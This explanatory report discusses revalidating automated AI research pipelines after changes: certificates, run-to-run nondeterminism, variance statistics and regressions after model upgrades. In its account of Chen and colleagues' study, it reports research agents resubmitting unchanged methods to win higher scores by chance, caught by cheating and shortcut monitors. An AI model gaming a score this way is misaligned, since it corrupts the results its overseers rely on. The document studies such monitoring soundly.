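# Revalidating automated research pipelines after model, prompt or tool changes

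## What is certified, and what a change does to the certificate

An automated research pipeline is a system in which AI models, guided by prompts and code, turn a research question into a reported finding. The models read the literature, plan and run a study, and write up the result. Code called the scaffold, or harness, manages their steps, memory and retries and passes their requests to tools such as search engines, programming environments and statistics packages. Graders, which can be people, programs or other models, decide whether the work succeeded. The pipeline's configuration is the exact versions and settings of all these parts at a given time.

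Pipelines can now produce findings faster than people can check them. One answer is to certify the pipeline so that nobody has to check every finding. A certificate here is a statement by a responsible party, based on tests, that a pipeline meets a stated standard in a stated configuration and for a stated use. But the configuration keeps changing as providers replace models, operators reword prompts and libraries release new versions. After such a change, the test results describe a system that is no longer in use. Revalidation means testing again to find out whether the changed pipeline still meets the standard.

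### Research pipelines in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, where two of the three authors work. Each agent had to retrain a small open model to reduce one unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In each run, four agents first survey the literature, then five researcher agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher agent picks a method, writes it up before seeing any result, trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submits it for scoring. It then reads everyone's scores on a shared leaderboard and tries again. The runs produced 1,601 methods in total.

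There were too many methods for people to inspect by re-running them, so most of the checking was automatic. One monitor model read each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the write-up. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on benchmarks whose test examples the agents never saw, and on a further hidden benchmark that their briefing did not identify. The best methods went on to Petri, an automated audit in which models invent scenarios to provoke the behaviour under study and judge the outcomes. Another monitor searched the transcripts for cheating and flagged 39 methods (2.4%), mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. For each of the ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

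Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a much more open-ended task. They took the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented GPUs to produce a paper. It ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several providers. The original researchers graded the results as they would conference submissions, and gave 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and responded to criticism by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, failed in much the same ways.

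A third system, The AI Scientist, covers the whole path from idea to manuscript and reviews its own papers. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), *Nature* published the work in March 2026, and one of the system's manuscripts had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The workshop acceptance is weak evidence of quality. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the workshop had a lower bar than the main conference, and Kirgis and colleagues report that one of three submitted manuscripts cleared the threshold.

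Claude Opus 4.8 thus did well at improving a score and badly at answering an open question. The scaffolds also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it still shows that a certificate has to cover a whole pipeline and a particular use, not just a model.

### Certifying the process instead of each result

The case for certifying pipelines rests on the volume of their output. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point to an October 2026 release in which OpenAI put 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts into one public repository. About 42% of the main results came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The rest need human referees, who could not get through them in any reasonable time. Drug makers have long had a similar problem, since testing a tablet destroys it. They test samples and rely on evidence about the process for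 the rest.

A certificate of this kind is a claim about rates. If the standard is that at least 85 findings in 100 hold, up to 15 may be wrong, and a reader cannot tell from the certificate which ones. That is probably acceptable for choosing which ideas deserve a follow-up study, but plainly not for setting the dose of a drug, where someone should still check the individual result.

The certificate also does not shift responsibility onto the machine. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists who use such agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer for the research. Pennock lists the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate the agents' performance as a topic for future work, and a certificate would have to meet that obligation.

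Fields use the words verification, validation and revalidation differently. Verification checks one item against its specification. Eigner and colleagues split such a check into the claim (what the paper states), the artefact (the script, proof or simulation that a program runs) and the verdict (what the program reports). A passing check links the verdict to the artefact but does not establish that the artefact expresses the claim. In one formal proof they cite, an estimate involved m+5 derivatives where the author's text had m+4.

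Validation tests whether the findings of the whole pipeline hold often enough in its intended use. A pipeline can pass every verification and still fail validation if each script runs and each proof compiles but the findings answer slightly different questions from the ones the researchers asked. Validation also has to examine more than the final paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that many methodological faults in AI-generated research may not show in the manuscript, and recommends that reviewers also examine the logs and the full code. Revalidation repeats as much of the validation as a change requires.

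After a change, a pipeline may be better, worse or the same, but the evidence behind its certificate no longer applies to it. Chen and colleagues apply the strictest possible rule on a small scale. Their monitor's approval covers only the exact code of a method, any edit requires a new approval, and the evaluator does not score code without one. The rule is workable because a model does the approving and can easily repeat it. Validating a whole pipeline takes expert labour, so under the same rule its certificate would be void most of the time. The operator and the certifier therefore need a way to decide which changes call for which tests.

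### No scheme yet covers research pipelines

As of October 2026, no scheme for certifying research pipelines appears to exist. The closest proposal, *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026), would certify papers rather than pipelines. Reviewers would first judge whether the knowledge in a paper is valid, as they do now. They would then grade the human contribution by asking whether the best pipeline available at submission could have produced the work.

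Eigner and colleagues set conditions that any tool must meet before it is used to check AI-produced results. The tool needs documented semantics, a validation record, version numbers so that a run can be repeated, complete output including warnings, and a known basis for trusting its results, such as formal proof or exact arithmetic. A proof checker or a statistics package can meet all of these conditions, but a language model acting as a judge would struggle to meet the requirement for documented semantics.

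Certification is further along in neighbouring fields. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a scheme that the British Standards Institution launched in October 2026 for chatbots, summarisation tools and similar applications. It tests the finished application, so the customer's data, prompts, retrieval system and guardrails all affect the result. A research pipeline should also be certified as a whole. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity, took a different approach in July 2026. It accredits firms that use AI when they test clients' security, and it can discipline those that break the rules. Accrediting the firm avoids part of the problem of change, because a firm lasts longer than the models it uses, but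 a client learns less about the configuration that did the work.

Certification would need technical testing as well as a review of documents. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) took a facial-emotion-recognition system through a full self-certification cycle and found that technical testing exposed reliability faults that a document review could miss. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. A certificate for research pipelines would initially lack independence too.

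Any rule for revalidating a research pipeline is therefore, for now, a proposal or an analogy. The analogies come from fields with established change control, mainly medical devices and drug manufacturing. Change control is a procedure by which an organisation records, assesses, tests and approves a change before anyone uses it.

### What the certificate has to record

Change control starts from a record of exactly what the tests covered. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as A = (π, T, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, T the set of tools, μ the model with its version and sampling settings, and ω the logic that controls the steps. A research pipeline needs a longer list, because its results also depend on the documents it retrieves, its graders and the infrastructure that runs the model. The certificate also specifies a use, a standard and an end date.

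Who can hold each item fixed depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. If a model's weights are open, operators can download them and run the model on machines they control.

| Item | What to write down | Who can fix it: hosted model | Who can fix it: self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot for every role; temperature, reasoning effort and other settings | Operator picks the snapshot and any exposed settings; provider controls the weights behind the name | Operator, with a checksum of the weights |
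| Prompts | Full text of instructions, templates and tool descriptions | Operator, apart from any text the provider adds | Operator |
| Scaffold | Commit (the identifier of one saved version of the code) and local patches | Operator | Operator |
| Tools and libraries | Version numbers, or a saved image of the software environment | Operator for local software; owners of outside services for the rest | Same |
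| Retrieval corpus | Dated copy of the documents | Operator for a saved copy; nobody for the live web | Same |
| Graders | Snapshot, prompt and rubric; for people, qualifications and instructions | Operator, except for hosted grader models | Operator, if the graders are self-hosted too |
| Serving system | Inference software, numerical precision, hardware | Provider | Operator |
| Intended use | Field, kinds of question, who relies on the findings | Operator and certifier | Same |
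| Standard | Threshold, test tasks, statistical rule | Certifier | Certifier |
| Expiry | End date, and events that end the certificate sooner | Certifier, within the provider's retirement date for the model | Certifier |

For the first row, it matters which kind of model name is recorded. Providers commonly offer a model both as a snapshot, a dated version they intend to keep fixed, and under an alias, a name they may point at a newer version at any time. If the record contains an alias, nobody can later establish which model the tests covered. A snapshot is much better, but the operator of a hosted model still has to trust the provider, because the operator cannot inspect the weights and the serving system may change. The settings also matter. Kirgis and colleagues made two trial runs with Claude Opus 4.8 without its extended reasoning and judged the resulting papers too poor to send to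 the expert graders.

Each role needs its own entry because a pipeline rarely contains only one model. In Chen and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.8 does the research and monitors the code, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, surveys the literature and acts as both auditor and judge in Petri. A new version of the judge could change every reported audit score even if the researcher agents stayed the same.

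Some of the prompts and documents do not exist yet when the certifier runs the tests. These agents keep a memory file of what they have tried, post results to a shared forum and add entries to the literature survey as they work. If a pipeline carries this material from one study to the next, after three months it will be working from text that no certifier has seen. The record should state what the pipeline starts with and whether anything carries over. The documents seem to affect results. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 29.4%. The researchers ran each condition once and call the difference only suggestive.

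Changes to these items are easy to miss. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, observes that a new model release, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can each alter behaviour while the host application's code stays the same, so monitoring the code repository alone would not detect them. Scaffold changes do appear in the repository, provided that someone records the emergency ones. Partway through their runs, Kirgis and colleagues had to patch a conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's reasoning models that crashed sessions. The patch restarted the session, with some loss of accumulated context, 14 times in one run and five times in the other. They doubt that this affected the outcome, but they could consider the question only because they had documented every intervention.

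An operator that uses a hosted model is responsible for things it does not control. In the trade article *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, Bradley recommends contracts that require advance notice of any model update, documents describing what changed, and a waiting period before the update reaches regulated work. Self-hosting removes most of the dependence on the model provider, but not the dependence on the live web or on outside services, such as the online paper-review tools that the agents in the NeurIPS experiments consulted.

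The standard needs the most careful wording of any entry. Chen and colleagues reject any method that clearly damages the small model's general capability, which they measure on three benchmarks. They explain that, at their sample sizes, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points on a benchmark and still pass, so a pass rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs. A certificate should state, as they do, how large a failure its tests could have missed.

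### Why research is hard to revalidate

Testers can compare the output of most software against a specification. Bhardwaj notes that AI agents often have no single correct output, only a range of acceptable ones. The problem is worse in research, because a study is rarely worth doing if its answer is already known. Certifiers can instead use reference tasks, a fixed set of research tasks with known or independently checked answers. Someone has to supply those answers, and if they are public, the model may have been trained on them.

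Kirgis and colleagues got around that problem by using unpublished papers, whose authors had spent months on the same question. They used only two papers because grading took days of work by specialists in the exact topic. One of the two has since become public, so its question is no longer a clean test for models trained from now on. In other fields there is also a delay, since a claim that a treatment prevents relapse for a year takes a year to check, and the provider may have replaced the model more than once by then.

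Graders are also a source of error. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second round. If a certifier relied on such reviews, a pipeline's pass rate could change only because the reviewers had changed. Model graders are cheaper, but their accuracy is hard to establish. The AI reviewer built into the NeurIPS experiments never accepted a draft and raised many of the experts' objections, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record.

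The worst case is an error that every grader misses. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes vague, hard-to-supervise tasks whose output can look compelling yet contain critical mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. If the same graders judged the old and new versions of a pipeline, both would pass despite such mistakes. Adding more models to the panel may not help. As Eigner and colleagues point out, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other, so their agreement doesn't show that the check addressed the claim.

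How much of this applies depends on the subject. Eigner and colleagues think existing tools mostly work well for mathematical identities, and for inequalities with an explicit certificate. The tools partly cover most results in statistics and simulation, and do not cover empirical claims that need fresh data. The first workable certificates will probably be for computational studies, where an independent team can repeat the whole analysis in days.

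### An invented example

This example uses an invented pipeline of that sort, with invented numbers. The pipeline runs on a hosted model, identified by snapshot in the record, and produces computational studies with one headline finding each. The certificate states that at least 85% of these findings hold when a team that did not help build the pipeline re-runs the study.

In the first test the team re-ran 200 studies, and 180 of the headline findings held, a rate of 90%. A sample of 200 leaves some doubt about the true rate, so the certifier looked at a lower bound. Wilson's formula, which Bhardwaj also uses as the main interval for agent tests, gives it as

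L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of studies and z the level of confidence in standard deviations. For a one-sided 95% bound z is 1.645, and with p = 0.90 and n = 200 the result is L ≈ 0.86. Roughly speaking, a pipeline whose true rate was below 86% would do as well as 180 out of 200 less than one time in twenty. The bound lies above 85%, and the certifier signed.

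The pipeline passed narrowly. With 179 findings holding, the lower bound would have been 85.4%; with 178, it would have been 84.8% and the pipeline would have failed. Suppose the operator then moves to a newer model, and 176 findings hold in a fresh test of 200 studies. The observed rate is 88%, still above the standard, but the lower bound has dropped to about 84%. The new model may be worse, or the old configuration might also have scored 176 on a second test, since results vary between runs of an unchanged pipeline.

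## Measuring how much the unchanged pipeline varies

In the invented example, the number of findings that held fell from 180 to 176 after the operator moved to a newer model. Before attributing the drop to the new model, the certifier needs to know how much the score varies when nothing changes. In published tests of AI agents, this run-to-run variation is often as large as that two-point drop. Operators can remove some of its causes, though this usually slows the pipeline. They can measure the remaining variation by running the unchanged pipeline several times on the same tasks.

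### Why the same configuration gives different results

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. For token i with score zᵢ, the probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, call this intentional nondeterminism. They also document an unintentional kind. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities that came back kept fluctuating, so anyone who monitors such values for signs of a changed model has to work with averages.

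The same prompt often produces different text from run to run, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding).

The main reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

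*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the changing order of additions to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide long sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The changes were commonly attributed to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit.

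To show the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

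Different GPUs also use different kernels, so moving a self-hosted model to another machine can change its output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. That is fewer than three problems, but it could easily reorder a ranking. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points. In FP32, which uses twice as many bits, the variation on these problems almost disappeared.

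Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, though the final answer may still have been the same. At most positions in the text, the top token leads by a wide margin, so rounding doesn't change which token is chosen. At about 1% of positions, the top two tokens are close enough that BF16 rounding can change the choice, and a long answer will almost certainly contain some of these positions.

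Some apparent hardware noise actually comes from changes in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for one model, Llama-3.2, inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used a different prompt on each day. In the worst case, this alone made GPUs that would otherwise have agreed diverge by 37.6%.

An unchanged pipeline can give different results because its tools depend on outside systems that change. A search engine may return new pages, a database may gain records, and a service may time out on one run but not the next. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, say an agent's failures are hard to reproduce partly because external state changes and retries alter how often a step runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that a web agent's score from one run depends on both its ability and the state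 of the sites it visited. An agent that makes more model calls has more chances to encounter a site in a bad state.

Controlling the environment reduces variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, seeded randomness, pinned model versions and temperature zero. With these controls, 25 of its 33 tasks gave practically the same result every time. The other eight accounted for most of the remaining variation, which arose where agents had to adapt to tight time or rate limits.

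Small differences grow over a long run because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from a busy server with reference answers that the same model had produced one at a time. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most diverged again almost at once.

In an agent, such a mismatch can change what the tools do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model at temperature zero on a repair to Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, but at the 94th, one run began a plan to search for a particular class and the other a plan to check the source code. With its first command, one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched one file patched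 the wrong place and broke the program, while the run that searched the directory made a correct repair.

Differences between runs can be hard to see. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), repeated runs used the same tools in the same order but passed them different values. In a research pipeline, this could mean running the same regression with a different cut-off for outliers. The change may be easy to miss in the finished paper, but it can determine whether the main finding holds.

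### How large the variation is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Across the ten repeats of each unchanged combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

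Setting the temperature to zero did not stop results from varying between runs. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, runs typically first differed at the 56th token instead of the 5th, but scores varied as much as before. Temperature zero also cut the model's success rate in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. An operator who uses it to make tests repeatable may therefore make the pipeline worse and still get varying results.

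Smaller studies give comparable figures. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran three models three times each and found standard deviations from 1.2 to 3.2 points. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), the Codex scaffold diagnosed the causes of system failures in three passes per model, scoring 62%, 69% and 76% with a weaker model and between 86.7% and 87.8% with a stronger one. Stronger models seem to vary less, partly because a success rate close to 100% leaves little room for variation.

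Results on individual tasks can also vary a lot between runs even when the average is steady. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent that all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 operations-research tasks three times each and solved 47 at least once, but only 14 every time. A pipeline's pass rate may therefore be stable even though a second run would not reproduce many of its findings.

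Results tend to vary most on complicated tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) records one model scoring 0.80 and then 0.10 on the same expense-claim task, and attributes such swings to the number of decisions at which runs can diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for the same reason, though they did not test this. Research runs, such as those by Chen and colleagues, last much longer than a typical software repair.

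The limited evidence from scientific work is more reassuring. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) ran biology agents three times per model and found the main scores largely stable. Rewording the prompts affected the results more than repeating the runs did.

Graders also add variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model judge scored the same finished agent runs three times, and the agents' success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. When the researchers repeated the agents' work from scratch, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. Three repeats are too few to show which source of variation is larger, but a certifier clearly cannot ignore variation from the grader.

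### What deterministic serving can and cannot do

Operators who host their own models can remove much of the numerical variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order at any batch size. The operations that needed this were normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. Attention was the hardest, because servers usually divide a long text into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

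With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

Other developers soon took up the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that it slowed SGLang, another serving program, by about 34% on average. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which fixes the random draws, so runs at temperatures above zero become repeatable too. At that time SGLang supported the method only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only on one or two GPUs. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page listed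 NVIDIA's H- or B-series GPUs as a requirement, while a later version adds older NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel.

Operators should still check the feature on their own machines. In a student project, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant under vLLM's first implementation, though they did not test the model for which its developers had claimed success. An engineer's post, *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, describes an equality test that still sometimes failed on one type of GPU with the feature on.

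Batch invariance alone does not make different types of GPU produce the same text. Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, on every GPU they tested. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the text then differed between GPUs on only one problem, and the final answer to that problem was the same.

Deterministic serving can also slow down other users' requests. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. In their alternative, the server generates text with the fast kernels, recomputes short stretches in a fixed order, and returns to the point of any mismatch. Only requests that need determinism go through this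 check, so an operator could reserve it for certification tests and audits.

An operator who uses a hosted model cannot install any of this and depends on what the provider offers. Even on a self-hosted system, a repeatable run can be wrong, because a pipeline that misreads a research question will misread it the same way every time. Runs are also repeatable only when the input is identical. A small edit to the prompt changes the scores of the tokens that follow and can change the rest of the run.

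A fixed seed also doesn't make the pipeline more reliable. Suppose a pipeline would get a task right on 70% of random attempts. With a fixed seed, every run produces the same outcome, so a certifier who sees ten successes learns nothing about the 30% of attempts that would have failed. Even a harmless edit can have the same effect as a new seed, and the pipeline may then fail. To measure variation on a deterministic server, the certifier has to change the seed between runs. Yuan and colleagues similarly advise people who can do several random runs to report the mean with error bars, and people who can do only one to use greedy decoding in FP32.

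A full playback of a recorded run also cannot show how much the model's behaviour varies, because it makes no new model calls. Chawla and Koul's system stores the model's replies and the tools' results so that developers can play them back. In tests with a simulated model, it reproduced six recorded failures without any difference over 20 repetitions. Playback is still useful for checking a repair to the scaffold or a tool.

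### Testing the pipeline against itself

The direct way to measure variation is to run the unchanged pipeline more than once and compare the runs as if they came from different versions, which engineers call an A/A test. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) in effect reports one, for a pipeline that ranks possible diagnoses of rare diseases. The developers removed, one at a time, agents that run after the ranking and cannot affect it. A deterministic pipeline would have shown no differences, but this one generated a new ranking on each rerun. On 624 patients, differences of 1 to 2.5 points in the share with the right diagnosis ranked first were within the normal range. In one comparison, the outcome changed for 57 patients. Someone who did not know the removed agents were irrelevant might have attributed the change to them.

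The certifier runs n reference tasks K times each with the configuration frozen. Every run should start from the same memory and documents, because runs that use lessons from earlier ones are not true repeats. The certifier should also spread the runs over several days and times of day, because server load and web content change. Four runs on one quiet night would probably understate the variation. Having the graders score some finished reports twice shows how much of the variation comes from grading.

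Suppose that the pipeline succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ. The variance of the results then has two parts. The part within tasks, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and it is zero if each task either always succeeds or always fails. The part between tasks, B, is the variance of pᵢ from one task to another, and it is large when some tasks are much harder than others. If the tasks are a random sample of the pipeline's intended work, the standard error of the measured success rate is

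SE = √((B + W/K)/n)

The formula assumes that results on different tasks vary independently. If an outage or a broken tool spoils many tasks at once, the true error is larger.

To estimate W, the certifier calculates p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × K/(K − 1) for each task, where p̂ᵢ is the task's observed success rate and K is the number of runs per task, and averages the results over the tasks. The estimate of B is the variance of the observed rates minus W/K. With two runs per task, the estimate of W is half the share of tasks with mixed outcomes, and with three runs it is a third of that share. The certifier cannot estimate W from a single run per task.

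These shortcuts put several of the published results on one scale. For Bjarnason and colleagues' study, W is the number of tasks times the square of the standard deviation between runs.

| Source | Observed variation | Implied W |
|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 100 tasks mixed over three runs | 0.02 |
| *CausalOdyssey* | 57 of 624 patients changed between two runs | 0.05 |
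| *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 | 21–22 of 100 tasks mixed over three runs | 0.07 |
| *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 of 107 tasks mixed over three runs | 0.10 |
| *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, weaker model | 30–36% of cases mixed over three runs | 0.10–0.12 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, median | Standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks | 0.11 |

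The data-processing figures allow a rough check of the method. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a W of 0.023 on 100 tasks predicts a between-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.2. For GPT-4o, the predicted value is about 2.7 and the measured value was 3.2. Three runs are too few to expect closer agreement.

For pass-or-fail results, B and W always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. The invented pipeline succeeds 90% of the time, so its B and W add up to 0.09. Suppose the A/A test gives B = 0.05 and W = 0.04. With 200 tasks run once each, the standard error is √(0.09/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. With four runs each, it is √(0.06/200), or about 1.7 points. More runs per task could never bring it below about 1.6 points, because they provide no information about tasks outside the sample.

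Repeats are more useful for comparing two versions on the same tasks. If both versions have the same success rate on each task, the hard tasks lower both scores equally and B cancels. The standard error of the difference is then

SE(difference) = √(2W/(Kn))

This gives a standard error of 2 points with one run per task and 1 point with four runs. If each version instead ran once on its own fresh sample of 200 tasks, B would not cancel and the standard error would be 3 points.

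If both versions ran once on the same 200 questions, the fall from 180 to 176 is a drop of two points, or one standard error, and an unchanged pipeline would show a drop at least that large about one time in six. If the second test used new questions, it would do so about one time in four. In either case, the drop is not good evidence that the newer model is worse. If each version had run four times on the same questions and the drop were still two points, an unchanged pipeline would show a drop that large only about one time in 40, and the certifier would have good reason to suspect the model.

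A real model change usually helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so B does not cancel completely and the standard error is somewhat larger than the estimate from the A/A test. The number of tasks and repeats a revalidation needs also depends on how large a drop the certifier will accept. The comparison formula depends only on the product of K and n, so 200 tasks run four times are as informative as 800 tasks run once. This helps research pipelines, because another run usually costs less than another reference task with a trustworthy answer.

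## How changes of model, prompt, scaffold and tools alter results

Operators are most likely to retest after changing the model, but some of the largest recorded effects come from changes to scaffolds and tools, which can be as small as a single setting or a renamed field. Most published studies use short tasks that have little to do with research, so their figures show what can happen but do not predict the effect on a particular pipeline.

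### A new model can keep its score and change its errors

A replacement model usually fails some tasks that the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these negative flips, and the reverse positive flips. Its negative flip rate is the share of all tasks that go from right to wrong. Some later papers divide instead by the number of tasks the old model got right, which gives a higher figure.

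A change in the total score shows only the difference between the number of tasks that become right and the number that become wrong. Suppose the operator of the invented pipeline changes the model, and the old and new versions each produce correct findings on 180 of 200 tasks. The score stays at 90%, but 16 tasks (8%) have a different outcome, eight of them newly wrong and eight newly right. The new version makes 20 errors, and eight of those (40%) are new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the negative flip impact.

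Sixteen changed outcomes are as many as we would expect without any change to the pipeline. Its A/A test gave W = 0.04, so two runs of the same version should disagree on 2W, or 8%, of the 200 tasks. The certifier should worry more if the flips fall in one research area. Suppose that 20 of the tasks are in epidemiology and the old version got 18 of them right. If all eight negative flips fall there, the new version gets only ten right, or 50%, while its score on the other 180 tasks rises from 90% to 94%. Ordinary variation would almost never put all eight in a tenth of the tasks, unless results on the epidemiology tasks already varied unusually often between runs. The pipeline would still meet the 85% standard on its certificate, but an epidemiologist who relied on that certificate would get a wrong finding about half the time.

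Model upgrades seem to improve performance in some subjects and worsen it in others. Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Cacioli classed 11.0% of the questions as reliably better and 10.3% as reliably worse, and in physics the losses outnumbered the gains. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse, and law was the subject where losses outnumbered gains.

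Cacioli's test for a reliable change has a low threshold. For the Llama pair, it counts a move from five right answers out of ten to seven as reliable. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two batches of ten will differ by two or more right answers in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli also compared the number of reliable changes with the number expected if the version labels were shuffled. Improvements exceeded chance in both pairs, but losses did so only in the Llama pair.

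Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips in five upgrades within model families, again with small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved, at least 8% of the old model's successes.

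Retesting only the tasks that the old model found hard is not safe for research, even though it would save work. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Sheng and Lu compared questions that flipped from right to wrong with questions that stayed right. The old model had been less confident about the flipped question in 74% to 84% of pairs. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the figure was 44% to 64%, and guessing would give 50%. A research finding is more like a program than a multiple-choice answer, because one wrong step anywhere can spoil it.

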